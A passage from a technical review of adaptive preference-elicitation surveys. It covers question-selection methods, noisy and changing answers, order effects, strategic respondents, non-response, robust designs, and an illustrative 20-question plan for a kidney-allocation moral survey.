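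In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five approximations. The task was to use a person's choices between pairs of short movement sequences to learn what they want a simulated robot to do. Each model was a small neural network that started with eight answers, followed by 60 questions chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs, either at random or by expected information gain. A simulated respondent answered according to the Bradley-Terry model and gave the wrong answer 5% to 15% of the time.

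The researchers measured how well each version predicted new answers over the whole course of learning, averaged across 12 tasks. A positive difference means that adaptive selection did better than random selection with the same approximation:

| Approximation | How it represents uncertainty | Adaptive minus random | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five networks trained separately | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
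| Laplace | A normal distribution around the best fit | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | Random samples of the weights in the network's final layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter | A normal distribution over 200 combinations of weights, updated after each answer | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | One network with a random 30% of its weights switched off each time | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Adaptive selection clearly helped with three of the approximations but not with dropout. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work showing that dropout approximates the posterior poorly. That would explain the result, since information gain is only as accurate as the uncertainty estimate it is computed from. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

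The Kalman filter, the researchers' own method, only tied with its random version when it chose questions adaptively. The ensemble gained the most from adaptive selection, partly because it did so poorly with random questions, but the adaptive Kalman filter still beat it by 0.05. Even with random questions, the Kalman filter would have been about 0.04 ahead of the adaptive ensemble, so in this case a better model mattered more than well-chosen questions.

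The number of samples does not explain the ranking. The ensemble had only five networks, while the other methods drew 100 samples each. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five samples, the Kalman filter still came out ahead.

The Kalman filter and last-layer MCMC did no better with two simpler selection scores, disagreement between the samples and uncertainty sampling, than with random questions. They were still the most accurate methods overall.

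The advantage of adaptive selection disappeared when Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated answers with labels from real people. None of the five adaptive versions beat its random counterpart, and none of the methods predicted the labels well. The researchers suspect this is because the labels came from many people with different preferences, which the models treated as one person's. Careless or inconsistent answers may also have contributed.

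## Noisy, changing and strategic answers

In an adaptive survey, a careless answer, or one the respondent would change tomorrow, affects the later questions as well as the estimate. Moral judgment is a hard test for these surveys because people often have to decide cases they have never thought about.

### How often people change their minds about a kidney

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their kidney pairs in each of the ten daily sessions, randomly mixed with other comparisons. On the pairs that divided participants, people departed from their own majority choice 10% to 18% of the time. Tossing a coin at each of the ten showings would give a rate of about 38%, so most people had a real preference but did not always follow it. They were least consistent on close calls, which many adaptive methods select.

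Many participants' feature weights also shifted between sessions. With only 60 answers per session, some of this shift must be estimation error, so the measured shift overstates how much people changed their minds.

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani and colleagues, followed more people and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Participants saw six repeated pairs of patients twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and were most consistent on the easiest pairs.

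People were also less consistent if they considered more features or took longer to answer. Careless clicking would not produce this pattern, because it would affect easy and hard pairs alike.

Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between the sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models:

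| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied on even fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

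The labels are relative, because a split at the median always puts half of the people on the unstable side. Still, individual neural-network models made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For the people unstable on both, models trained on one session usually made more errors on questions asked longer after that session. Random noise alone would keep the error rate constant, so at least some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

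A participant who stops considering some features partway through may be tired, or may have worked out what she cares about, and her choices don't show which. Her early answers are the better guide if she is tired, but her later ones are better if she has worked out what she cares about.

### Preferences that change during the survey

Participants in the two kidney studies did not answer adaptively chosen questions, so the results cannot show how unstable answers affect adaptive selection. The 2024 simulations by Keswani and colleagues address this. Each condition had 50 simulated respondents, who judged patients on 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. Most had linear preferences with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. One adaptive method used BALD, and the other picked the pair nearest to its current boundary. The software scored 1,000 new candidate pairs before each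 question. When preferences were stable, linear and free of noise, both methods beat random selection in every condition.

The researchers then had each respondent's weights change once, for example after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons:

| Change in the respondent | Adaptive methods compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the most important feature | With 5 features and an early change, BALD was ahead again within 10 questions. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30, both methods were level or behind |
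| Keeps only one feature, picked at random | Much the same, with a larger drop in accuracy at the change |
| Switches to unrelated weights | With 5 features, BALD was ahead within 20 questions. With 10 features, both methods were level or behind |
| Keeps the four most important features | Both methods recovered well and stayed ahead |

Respondents who went the other way, from one feature to all of them, produced results similar to those for simplification.

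The paper attributes the slow recovery to the adaptive methods' dependence on earlier answers. For example, suppose a respondent in the three-rule kidney example follows rule A (life years) for nine questions and then switches to rule B (waiting time). She makes no mistakes, but the software assumes that 10% of answers are flipped. Each answer to a pair that separates the two rules multiplies or divides the odds between them by nine. Adaptive selection asks only such pairs, while random selection wastes one question in three on the easy pair.

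| Questions since the switch | Odds under adaptive selection | Odds under random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 775 million to 1 for rule A | 1 million to 1 for rule A |
| 6 | 1,458 to 1 for rule A | 162 to 1 for rule A |
| 9 | 2 to 1 for rule A | 2 to 1 for rule A |
| 12 | 365 to 1 for rule B | 41 to 1 for rule B |

Adaptive selection learned the old rule faster, so it has more to unlearn. Both methods need nine more questions to return to the starting odds, and adaptive selection pulls ahead only after that. If the respondent had switched rules after question 30 of a 50-question survey, neither method would have recovered before the survey ended.

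The simulations fitted a boundary to all the answers instead of calculating odds, but old answers similarly slowed the estimate's adjustment to new preferences. The number of features matters because the software must relearn every weight. A change after question 10 leaves 40 new answers, or eight for each of five weights. A change after question 30 leaves 20, or only two for each of ten weights. The respondents who kept four features were easier to follow because many of their old answers still fitted their new preferences.

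Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some of the first answers or giving recent answers more weight. If the software reduces the weight of every past answer by 10% each time a new one arrives, all the past answers together never count for more than ten new ones. If a respondent's preferences change at question 30, the new answers then outweigh the old ones within seven questions, instead of the roughly 30 needed with equal weights. This works less well for respondents whose preferences are stable, because the software can never become more certain than ten answers would make it.

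Nearly half of the participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* belonged to the two groups that simplified. If they simplified by keeping what mattered most to them, their change resembles the milder cases in the simulations. It also took place over days, while most adaptive surveys take minutes. The simulated changes may therefore be more drastic than any a typical person makes in a single sitting.

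### Respondents who don't add up the features

The same simulations included respondents whose reasoning the linear model could not reproduce. Some used a decision tree, a set of if-then rules such as giving priority to patients over 50 and ignoring their exact age. With many features, BALD was slightly more accurate than random selection after 30 comparisons. With few features, both adaptive methods did about as well as random selection or worse.

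A respondent whose preferences follow a tree sorts patients into a few groups and values everyone in a group equally. Two patients with similar scores under the linear model probably have similar values on the features that matter, so they are likely to fall into the same group. If they do, she is indifferent between them and her answer provides almost no information. Close pairs would therefore be a poor choice for her, though the simulations did not test this explanation separately.

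Other respondents used interactions, for example by giving more weight to dependents if the patient was young. Both adaptive methods could still beat random selection after 30 comparisons when there were far fewer interactions than features. Accuracy fell as interactions became more common.

In the last version, respondents used features that were missing from the software's model. As more features were missing, all three methods became less accurate and the advantage of adaptive selection shrank. Close pairs are again the problem, because a missing feature can easily decide the answer. If the modeled features put patient A ahead by 0.2 and a missing feature puts B ahead by 3, the respondent picks B. If the modeled features put A ahead by 8, the respondent still picks A, and the answer gives correct information about the modeled features' weights.

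### Noise in the answer and noise in the weights

Keswani and colleagues also compared two kinds of inconsistency. With response noise, the respondent has fixed weights but makes an error when comparing the two utilities:

$$\text{choose A if}\quad u(A)-u(B)+\varepsilon>0,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

With preference noise, she draws slightly different weights for every pair, centred on her usual weights *w*\*:

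$$w\sim\mathcal{N}\left(w^*,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{d}I\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of features, and *σ* sets the amount of noise.

With response noise, BALD stayed ahead of random selection even at high values of *σ*, and at *σ* = 2 it took the lead after about 20 comparisons. The nearest-pair method was ahead only when there was little noise, probably because it selects close pairs without allowing for noise in the answers. With preference noise, both adaptive methods did about as well as random selection at almost every level of *σ* above zero.

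Part of this contrast comes from the scale of the noise. Features in the simulations ranged from 1 to 10. If both patients' values are uniform random draws, preference noise adds an error to the utility gap with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt d}\times\sqrt{16.5\,d}\approx 4.1\,\sigma$$

The same *σ* therefore produces about four times as much noise in the preference version. With five features and *σ* = 2, response noise reverses roughly 12% of answers to random pairs, and preference noise roughly 32%. Comparing the two at equal reversal rates would show how much the type of noise itself matters.

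There is good reason to expect some difference even then, because an adaptive method can overcome response noise, but not preference noise, by choosing patients who differ more. If every difference between two patients doubles, the utility gap doubles. The error from response noise stays the same size, so the answer becomes more reliable, but the error from preference noise also doubles, so the answer is no more reliable than before.

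When the researchers made the noise fade as the survey went on, BALD gained a clearer lead under response noise. Under preference noise, the adaptive methods still needed the noise to be small.

The 12% figure is within the range that Boerstler and colleagues found for contested pairs, so BALD's good results with response noise may be relevant to real surveys. But real people's answers could have either kind of noise, or both. Answers to close pairs are unstable under both models, so it is hard to tell the two apart from repeated questions alone.

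The goal of the survey can also affect how well a selection score handles noise. Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, tried to find out which of six theories best described a person's choices between lotteries. In simulations with error rates of 5% to 20%, information gain could perform poorly, and EC², the score that Imai and Camerer later used, identified the right theory with significantly fewer questions. This may be because information gain can also favor questions that reveal the parameters within a theory, which may not help to tell the theories apart.

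Random selection was the only baseline in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues. A tie with it is disappointing for an adaptive method, and a good fixed set might have beaten both. The researchers suggest a tougher baseline for future tests, a curated list of questions that were informative about earlier respondents. They also call for human studies that compare adaptive and random questions, since every respondent in their simulations was artificial.

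### When the order of the questions affects the answers

A question can influence the answer to the next one. After a comparison involving small children, for example, people may pay more attention to dependents. Keswani and colleagues say adaptive selection assumes that question order does not affect answers, but they did not test this assumption in their simulations.

Suppose half the respondents care mainly about life years and the other half mainly about waiting time. Both groups split evenly on a later pair that tests how much dependents matter. But if a question about children comes just before that pair, 70% choose the patient with dependents. The adaptive software happens to ask the children question just before the pair only when a respondent seems to care about life years.

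| How the survey orders the questions | Life-years group | Waiting-time group |
|---|---|---|
| Children question never first | 50% | 50% |
| Children question always first | 70% | 70% |
| Random order | 60% | 60% |
| Adaptive order | 70% | 50% |

A fixed or random order can distort the overall level, but it affects both groups equally. With the adaptive order, people who value life years seem to care more about dependents, although both groups care about them equally. A system that fills gaps from other people's answers could then apply this false link to new respondents.

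More respondents would not solve the problem. If the software follows a strict rule, everyone with the same earlier answers gets the same next question. No one with those answers saw the questions in another order, so an analyst cannot separate the effect of the order from that of the preferences. The likelihood argument for ignoring the selection rule doesn't help either, because it relies on each answer depending only on the current question and the respondent's preferences.

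Both kidney studies randomised the order of their scenarios. *Moral Change or Noise?* also shuffled the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. This protects comparisons between people from order effects, but these effects could still cause some of the inconsistency on repeated pairs, since a different question came before the pair each time.

### Answers meant to steer the survey

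People can misreport their preferences in any survey. In an adaptive one, a false answer can also lead to later questions with better options for the respondent. Suppose a study asks a respondent to choose twice between money now and money in a month, then pays out one of her two choices at random. The first question offers 10 dollars now or 12 later. If she chooses the 12, the software next offers 10 now or 11 later. If she chooses the 10, the software raises the later amount to 16.

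A patient respondent would choose $12 and then $11 if she answered honestly, for an average payment of $11.50. If she pretends to be impatient, she takes $10 and then $16, for an average of $13. The software then estimates that she needs between $12 and $16 to wait, when $11 would have been enough.

Ray looked for this behaviour in an experiment with 57 people from two Californian universities. Participants received some money at the start and made 30 choices between lotteries, one of which determined their payment according to the lottery they had chosen. Ray found no sign of manipulation in the data and also concluded that it was infeasible in practice. To plan a useful lie, a participant would have needed to predict how an answer would change the probabilities of six theories and which lotteries the software would offer next.

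People who manipulate the experiment by misrepresenting themselves early on should look like a different type by the final round, and they should take longer to answer because they have to plan ahead. Ray also tested for manipulation by comparing two versions of the experiment, with 27 and 30 participants, and found no significant difference in how the software classified participants. With groups this small, a substantial effect could have gone undetected. If about half of the participants belonged to one type, its share would have had to differ between the versions by about 26 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

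Some designs make it harder to plan a lie than others. Few people could outguess software that is comparing six theories, but many would notice that refusing an offer brings a better one, as it does in haggling. Hiding the selection rule is therefore a weak safeguard when the pattern is easy to spot.

Changing how respondents are paid is safer. Daviet's *Sequential Optimal Inference for Experiments with Bayesian Particle Filters* lists strategic manipulation as a challenge for adaptive experiments and mentions a different incentive scheme as a possible remedy. One such scheme would draw the paid question from a fixed list before the survey begins. The software would then choose for the respondent, using what it has learned about her.

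In the example, the list might offer 10 dollars now against 11, 12 or 16 later. The software would choose the later amount for the honest respondent in all three cases, so she would receive 13 dollars on average. If she pretended to be impatient, it would choose the later amount only when that was 16 dollars, and she would receive 12 on average, so honesty now earns her more. This works only if respondents understand the scheme and the model is good enough to choose well for them.

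In a moral survey, a respondent is more likely to want influence than money. A surgeon who wants the kidney programme to favour life years could exaggerate that view in a fixed survey too, but she would have to do so for the whole list. The survey in the three-rule example stopped after three consistent answers, so three false ones would be enough. A minimum number of questions makes this harder. Repeating pairs helps less, because it catches people who contradict themselves, and someone who exaggerates on purpose may be very consistent.

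### Questions that people skip

Respondents can also decline to answer. The effective EIG from *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, published in August 2026, allows for this by multiplying a question's EIG by its chance of a reply. The software estimates that chance separately for each number of options, starting with a prior and updating it as people answer or skip:

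$$\hat P(\text{reply})=\frac{\alpha+\text{answered}}{\alpha+\beta+\text{answered}+\text{skipped}}$$

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 1, and people have answered three out of ten seven-option questions and eight out of ten two-option questions. The estimated reply rates are 33% and 75%. If a seven-option question would yield 0.5 bits and a two-option question 0.3, their effective scores are 0.17 and 0.23, so the software asks the two-option question.

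The researchers tested the method in a simulation in which the software estimated how popular seven products were in a population. It could show any two or more of the products at a time, which gives 120 possible questions, and it had 100 attempts to get an answer:

| Way of choosing | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.01304 |
| Ordinary EIG | 0.01519 |
| Effective EIG, all questions scored | 0.01192 |
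| Effective EIG, 80 scoring steps per question | 0.01171 |

Ordinary EIG ended with an error 16% higher than that of random selection, probably because it kept choosing long questions that people often skipped. Including the chance of a reply reduced the error to about 9% or 10% below that of random selection. The last two methods did about equally well, so the software did not need to score every question. These gains are modest and come from simulated respondents, but they show that non-response can turn an advantage over random selection into a disadvantage.

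The method would make no difference to a survey about pairs of kidney patients. Every question has two options, so the software would multiply every score by the same reply rate, leaving the ranking unchanged. A useful version would have to predict which pairs people skip, perhaps from how closely matched the two patients are.

The method also treats a skipped question as uninformative and leaves the posterior unchanged. This can bias the results if people with different preferences skip at different rates. Suppose a population is evenly split between patient A and patient B, but those who favour B skip the question half the time. About two-thirds of the answers will then favour A, and surveying more people won't correct the bias.

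A skip can be informative about an individual. In the first kidney example, the utility gap between the patients is 0.8 for someone who cares most about dependents and 1.2 for someone who favours medical benefit. If people skip 40% of pairs with a gap below 1 and 10% of the others, a single skip raises the probability that someone cares most about dependents from 50% to 80%. Choosing patient B raised it only to 75%.

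## Combining fixed, adaptive and random questions

A survey can mix fixed, adaptive and random questions, but each question used as a safeguard takes the place of one the software could have chosen for its information. In a survey of about 20 questions, a safeguard has to prevent a failure serious enough to justify losing that question.

### Starting everyone on the same questions

A fixed core is a short list of questions that every respondent answers first, in the same order. Researchers can compare people's core answers directly, without relying on the response model. The adaptive order effects described above can't distort these answers, because everyone has seen the same earlier questions.

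Fixing the first core question need not reduce the information collected, since software that gives every respondent the same prior also gives everyone the same first question. In the three-rule example, fixing the second question as well reduced the information from two answers by about 5%.

A core also helps if the software would choose badly at the start. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites benchmarks in which random selection beat well-known adaptive strategies when there were no initial labels and the budget was small. The paper explains that many adaptive strategies favour outliers, and that the resulting poor data lead to more poor choices.

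This evidence is indirect, because the researchers say that hardly anyone has studied the problem in preference learning. In Keswani and colleagues' 2024 simulations, adaptive methods beat random selection in every condition with stable, linear and noise-free respondents. The risk is probably smaller for a model with a few weights and a sensible prior than for a large model with no information.

Fayazbakhsh and colleagues propose training the model before asking any questions. They find the direction along which the cases in the data vary most, called the first principal component, and label pairs of cases by their order along it. The software then asks questions to correct this rough model. This method beat adaptive methods that started with no information in tests with a simulated respondent, on data about topics such as creditworthiness and career success.

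This approach makes sense for social and economic data, where income, education and health tend to rise together. It would be a strange starting point for a kidney survey. Patients might differ most in age, but we can't infer from that whether a respondent wants to favour the young or the old.

A few random questions are a simpler start, but they can miss small groups. In Dasgupta's example, five random questions missed both small groups 59% of the time. A hand-picked core can include a case from each group if the researcher knows the groups exist.

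### Testing the model with random audits

Random audit questions can find problems that the researcher did not think of. Each one is a scenario drawn at random from the target distribution. The software predicts the answer before showing the question and records whether the prediction was right. It can then use the answer to update the posterior, as it would any other answer.

Suppose the model is wrong about a region that holds 5% of the situations in the target distribution. The chance that *n* audit questions include at least one from that region is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

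| Audit questions | Chance of reaching the region |
|---|---|
| 4 from one respondent | 19% |
| 20 from one respondent | 64% |
| 200 pooled across respondents | Over 99.9% |

Even a survey that used all 20 questions as audits would miss the region more than a third of the time. With fifty respondents and four audits each, at least one audit would almost certainly fall in it.

Even when questions reach the region, researchers may not notice the error. Suppose the region consists of pairs in which a heavy drinker leads on every feature in the model, and all 50 respondents refuse to choose him. The model assumes that 10% of answers are flips, so the researcher expects about 20 wrong predictions in 200. The refusals raise the average to 29. A count that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the total is only a weak warning, and it does not show the cause.

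The error becomes obvious if the researcher sorts the wrong predictions by feature. About ten of the 200 audits will involve a leading heavy drinker, and the model will get all of them wrong, when only one error would be expected. This check works only if the profiles record how much each patient drinks, even though the model ignores it.

Pooling is much less useful if few people share the exception. If only one respondent in five refuses heavy drinkers, the ten relevant audits will reveal about three wrong predictions. Three or more wrong predictions would occur by chance 7% of the time, so the researcher might reasonably ignore them.

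The information lost to audits depends on how much better adaptive questions are than random ones. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones for CAPE and ten in Imai and Camerer's trial. At those rates, replacing four adaptive questions with random audit questions loses about as much information as dropping one or two adaptive questions.

### Reweighting the adaptive answers

An analyst can partly correct for scenarios that adaptive selection over-represents by weighting the answers, as in the age example. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, base the weights on how likely the software was to ask each question. For a pool of *N* scenarios and a survey of *M* questions, the weight of the *m*-th answer is

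$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Here *q*ₘ is the probability of picking that scenario from those the software has not yet asked about. If all the remaining scenarios are equally likely, every weight is 1. In a large pool, a scenario with twice the average chance of selection gets a weight of about one half. The formula is more complicated than dividing by the probability because the software never asks the same question twice.

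The correction works only if every scenario has some chance of being selected. Suppose the model is wrong about every pair in the heavy-drinker region and 10% of all other pairs, so its true error rate is 14.5%. If the software never asks about the heavy-drinker region, the weighted estimate averages 9.5%.

Ordinary adaptive software always asks the question with the highest score, so no other question can be chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either picking a question at random with a small probability and asking the top one the rest of the time, or using a softmax rule, under which a higher score makes a question more likely to be chosen but never certain.

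The first option is easy to add, but its weights can be extreme. With a pool of 1,000 scenarios, a survey of 20 questions and a 10% chance of a random pick, an answer to a randomly picked question gets a weight of about 10, and an answer to a top-scoring question gets 0.02 or less. On average, two of the 20 questions are picked at random, and their answers carry about 99% of the total weight, so the adaptive answers barely affect the results. A softmax rule can give more even weights, but the software then asks more low-scoring questions.

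Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved predictions from a straight line fitted to curved data, but slightly worsened those from a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. A flexible network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. Adaptive selection collects difficult cases, which makes the errors look larger. The two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can make predictions worse.

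The weights are more likely to help with a linear preference model, because it is closer to the straight line. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them more generally for estimating a finished model's accuracy, where they are safer than in training.

### A score that includes representativeness

Reweighting corrects the data after the survey, whereas a different selection score can change which data the software collects. Tang and colleagues start with the expected information gain of a candidate question *q* and multiply it by two other factors:

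$$\text{R-IDeA}(q)=\text{EIG}(q)\times\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{D(\text{questions so far and } q)}{D(\text{questions so far})}\right)\times S\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(q)-g(q)|-\tau}{\kappa}\right)$$

The name stands for representative, informative and de-amplifying. *D* measures the distance between a set of questions and the target distribution, so the second factor favours questions that make the survey more representative. The setting *λ* controls how much representativeness matters.

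The third factor is meant to favour questions whose answers push the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's built-in error, so that the cross term in the error decomposition shrinks. The software trains a second model, *g*, to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with the main model, *f̂*. The function *S* turns the gap between their predictions into a number between 0 and 1, which is above one half when the gap exceeds *τ*.

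For example, suppose *λ* and *τ* are 0.5 and *κ* is 1. One candidate is an extreme case and the other is typical of the waiting list:

| | Extreme case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| EIG (bits) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Distance from the target, relative to before | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Score after the second factor | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Gap between the two models' predictions | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Third factor | 0.65 | 0.40 |
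| Final score | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The second factor puts the typical case narrowly ahead, but the third makes the software choose the extreme one.

The third factor depends on the size of the disagreement, but whether two errors cancel depends on their direction. Suppose the true rating is 0 and the best version of the model predicts 1. Estimates of 5 and −3 both differ from that prediction by 4, but in opposite directions. This example contradicts Tang and colleagues' proof that a large enough disagreement guarantees the right direction, so their experiments are better evidence for the score than their theory is.

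They tested it on three tasks, each with a wrong model. In the first, the software fitted a straight line to ten points from a quadratic curve, across 20 runs. In the second, it located two signal sources from 30 measurements while assuming the wrong signal strength and background level. In the third, it chose when to take ten blood samples after a drug dose, using a model with two absorption rates when the true process had one.

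In the main comparison, R-IDeA had lower error on all three tasks than random selection, ordinary EIG and a version without the third factor. On the last two tasks, its questions were less representative than those of any other method, so representativeness alone can't explain its low error.

R-IDeA's performance depends on its settings, however. It did worse than random selection with *λ* = 0.25 on the blood samples and on the curve when the researchers added a cubic term to the true function, and with *λ* = 1 on the signal sources. The best value of *τ* also varied, from 0.5 for the quadratic curve to 10 for the blood samples. A researcher with 20 answers per person and no known truth would have little basis for choosing either setting, and Tang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They also didn't test the score on choices between options.

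### Discounting surprising answers

Other robust methods change how the software learns from an answer. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function *ℓ*, which measures how badly an answer *y* fits a set of preferences *θ*:

$$p(\theta\mid y,q)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_\theta(q,y)}$$

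If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and *ω* is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A smaller *ω* makes each answer count for less. In the three-rule example, an answer that separates two rules multiplies the odds between them by nine when *ω* = 1 but only by three when *ω* = 0.5, so it then takes two such answers to shift the odds as much as one did before.

The preferred loss gives less weight to answers far from the model's expected value. An answer three scale units away gets 32% of the maximum weight. The software uses the same loss to choose questions, so answers that look like errors also count for less in its estimate of how informative a question will be.

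In a simulated search for two signal sources with some corrupted measurements, the new method of Barlas and colleagues located both sources, but the ordinary adaptive method did not. Across a range of tests, they found that their method did about as well as the ordinary one when the model was right and usually better when the model was wrong.

They tested for outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are different from a missing feature. A method that gives less weight to answers the software didn't predict would discount a principled refusal to choose a heavy drinker as well as a careless slip. Their preferred loss function also requires numerical answers, so it would suit ratings but not choices between two patients.

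Another approach is to generate possible answers with a better model than the one the survey will fit. In a method by Overstall and McGree, described in the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a "designer" model generates the possible answers and a simpler "fitted" model determines how useful each would be. Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree later combined a flexible model of the possible answers with loss-based learning, according to Barlas and colleagues. *Optimal experimental design* calls several related remedies "at best a partial solution", because the researcher still has to come up with a better model.

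None of these changes would get the software to ask about the easy pair with the heavy drinker. That pair's score stays at zero however much the software discounts the answer and whichever model generates it. R-IDeA has the same problem because it multiplies that zero by its other factors.

Research on robust designs is moving quickly. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2025 workshop paper by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises earlier loss-based methods as ad hoc and proposes choosing questions for the worst case, using one calculation that covers both the possible answers and what the software learns from them.

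### Asking whether the model has the right form

A survey can also ask directly about preferences that the model leaves out. *GUIDE*, which scores several types of question by information gain, keeps a list of rules alongside its weights. A hard rule excludes an option, and a soft rule only counts against it.

To find possible rules, the software can ask about a threshold, such as a level of risk that an investor would never accept, or about a condition, such as accepting high fees only in return for high profits. It also looks for options that rank highly but break a rule the user has stated, and asks whether the rule is absolute. If the user's choices keep breaking a hard rule, the software makes it a soft one.

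In the kidney survey, a threshold question might be whether any amount of drinking should rule a patient out, which would reveal the exception in one answer. But the software can look for contradictions only with rules it already includes, and it drops questions about rules that seem unlikely to exist. A user can also mention a missing consideration in free text, and the system can add it as a new dimension if the data on the options contain suitable features.

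Before stopping, *GUIDE* tests its recommendation by asking about pairs for which an unexpected answer would change the leading option. It resumes the survey if the recommendation changes. These checks are useful for a single decision, but they cannot replace random audits, because the current model still determines which pairs appear able to change the recommendation.

The researchers tested the system on five simulated investors choosing from 75 portfolios, with 50 runs each. They measured regret, which is how much less the investor values the recommended portfolio than the best one:

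| Turn | OPEN | *GUIDE*, pairs only, no population data or new dimensions | *GUIDE*, pairs only | Full *GUIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

Most of the improvement came from population data and the search for new dimensions. The extra question types reduced regret only slightly by turn 5, but by turn 15 the full system had three times the regret of the version that asked only about pairs. The researchers suspect that some late questions looked informative but worsened a model that already fitted well.

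The test may understate the value of asking about rules, because each simulated investor's true utility was linear and so the rule questions had few exceptions to reveal. The results still support asking about the form of the model early and only a few times.

### Checking for a misleading prior

A model can have the right features but a wrong prior about how people respond to a particular survey. In *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning Under Prior Misspecification*, Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023) distinguish information that carries over to other settings from information about the current setting. In a kidney survey, how much someone values waiting time should carry over, unlike a habit of picking the patient on the left.

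Suppose a respondent cares mainly about waiting time, and the software assigns equal probability to her caring mainly about waiting time or mainly about life years. It shows her a pair in which the patient with more life years to gain is on the left. The software assigns a 10% probability to her picking that patient if she cares mainly about waiting time, and 90% if she cares mainly about life years. Because she has a habit of picking the patient on the left, she actually picks that patient 60% of the time.

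*Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (2024) measures what the software learns in such cases by the expected logarithm of the posterior probability of the truth divided by its prior probability:

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}+0.4\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}\approx-1.05 \text{ bits}$$

The result is negative, so on average the answer makes the software's estimate of what she values less accurate. The software can't do this calculation for a real respondent, whose true preference is unknown.

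Sloman, Bharti and Kaski developed a diagnostic for the risk of this kind of mistake. When the risk is high, their method first asks about the current setting. Otherwise, it asks about what should carry over. In the example, the software could repeat the pair with the patients swapped, which would help separate her habit from her preference. This uses a question but makes the next answers easier to interpret. So far the researchers have shown only a proof of concept with simulated participants.

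### An illustrative plan for 20 questions

The following plan is an untested illustration. It assumes 50 respondents, profiles that record more features than the model uses, and a sample of realistic cases for the audits.

| Questions | How the survey chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The same four pairs for everyone, in the same order | Start the model and compare respondents |
| 5 | An open question about anything that should rule a patient out or put them first | Find missing features and rules |
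| 6–19 | Ten adaptive pairs and four random audits, with the audit positions drawn in advance | Learn individual preferences and test the model |
| 20 | Question 2 again, with the patients swapped | Check for inconsistency, change and position habits |

The core could contain two pairs that separate the main features, one pair with a seemingly obvious answer and one hard case. The open question comes after the core so that it can't influence those four answers. It comes before the adaptive questions so that the software can use any new feature the respondent mentions, if the profiles record it. The open question may still draw respondents' attention to whatever they mention, which is a reason to ask it in the same place for everyone.

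The software should ask all four audit questions even when its predictions for a respondent have high confidence, because the audits also test whether that confidence is justified. With 50 respondents, this gives 200 predictions to check. The researcher should first count the errors and then sort them by every recorded feature. Any pattern found this way should be tested with new questions, because searching many features will turn up some patterns by chance.

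A researcher can learn little about any one person from the repeated question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, so a researcher might expect three to ten changes among 50 respondents. Twenty changes would suggest that preferences had shifted during the survey or that many people were favouring one side of the screen.

At the rates from CAPE and from Imai and Camerer's trial, using fixed or random pairs for the core and audits loses as much information as one to four adaptive questions would provide. If the open question and the repeat add nothing to the estimate, the total loss is about three to six questions out of 20. That is a lot to give up if earlier surveys have already shown that the model predicts well, and a researcher could then cut the core or the audits.

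For a single respondent, four audits have only a 19% chance of reaching a region that holds 5% of situations. A better design would keep the open question, replace two of the audits with hand-picked cases that could expose a serious mistake, and let the respondent review the model's predictions before anyone acts on them.
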